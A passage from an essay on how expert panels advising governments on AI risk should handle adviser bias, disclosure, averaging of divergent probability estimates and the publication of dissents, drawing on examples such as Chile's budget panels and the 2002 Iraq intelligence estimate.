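Disclosing earlier statements takes even less effort. It would help a minister to interpret biased advice, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, and to see whether an adviser's estimates changed with a new job. But disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people gave advice on the value of a jar of coins and earned more if the listener guessed high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and listeners didn't discount the advice enough. The result may not carry over to advisers motivated by their beliefs about AI, but it is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone to correct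 for bias. Disclosure also puts people who published their estimates at a disadvantage to those who never did, who have nothing to disclose.

Chile's experience gives some support for keeping estimates separate from recommendations. Independent panels there seem to have removed the optimistic bias from official budget forecasts. For AI, one group might estimate the probabilities and the effects of each policy, and another might weigh those estimates and make recommendations. The groups would have to talk, because the first can estimate only the effects of policies that somebody has thought of, but too much contact would end the separation.

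A panel of people who disagree would provide the sceptical readers that Mandel and Barnes credit for the accuracy of Canadian intelligence. Judging by the 2023 collaboration, its members probably won't come to agree. But they can produce an accurate account of each side's reasons and a list of events that would change people's minds, which is more than most governments have now.

Whoever runs the panel should resist the urge to average its forecasts. The ordinary mean of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but their geometric mean, which many forecasting researchers prefer for numbers this far apart, is

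$$\sqrt{0.0012 \times 0.20} \approx 1.5\%$$

A policy with a threshold of 5% would pass under one formula and fail under the other, so the choice of formula would decide the outcome without anybody noticing. Equal numbers on each side would also imply that informed opinion is evenly split. The organisers should therefore say how common each view is among experts, as far as surveys show.

Members who disagree with the majority can record their dissent. Even the Warnock committee, which the American Scientist reviewer admires for its consensus, printed dissents in its report, including one from members who opposed all research on human embryos. A dissent may give someone an excuse to do nothing, much as tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation for years. Asking dissenters for a probability and their reasons would help, because a member who puts the risk at 2% when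 the majority says 10% may still support most of the same policies.

Recorded dissents also have to appear in the versions people read. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly disagreed in the classified estimate, but the public version released that month left out its dissent. Requiring an AI panel to include dissents in every published version, even summaries, would add perhaps a page.
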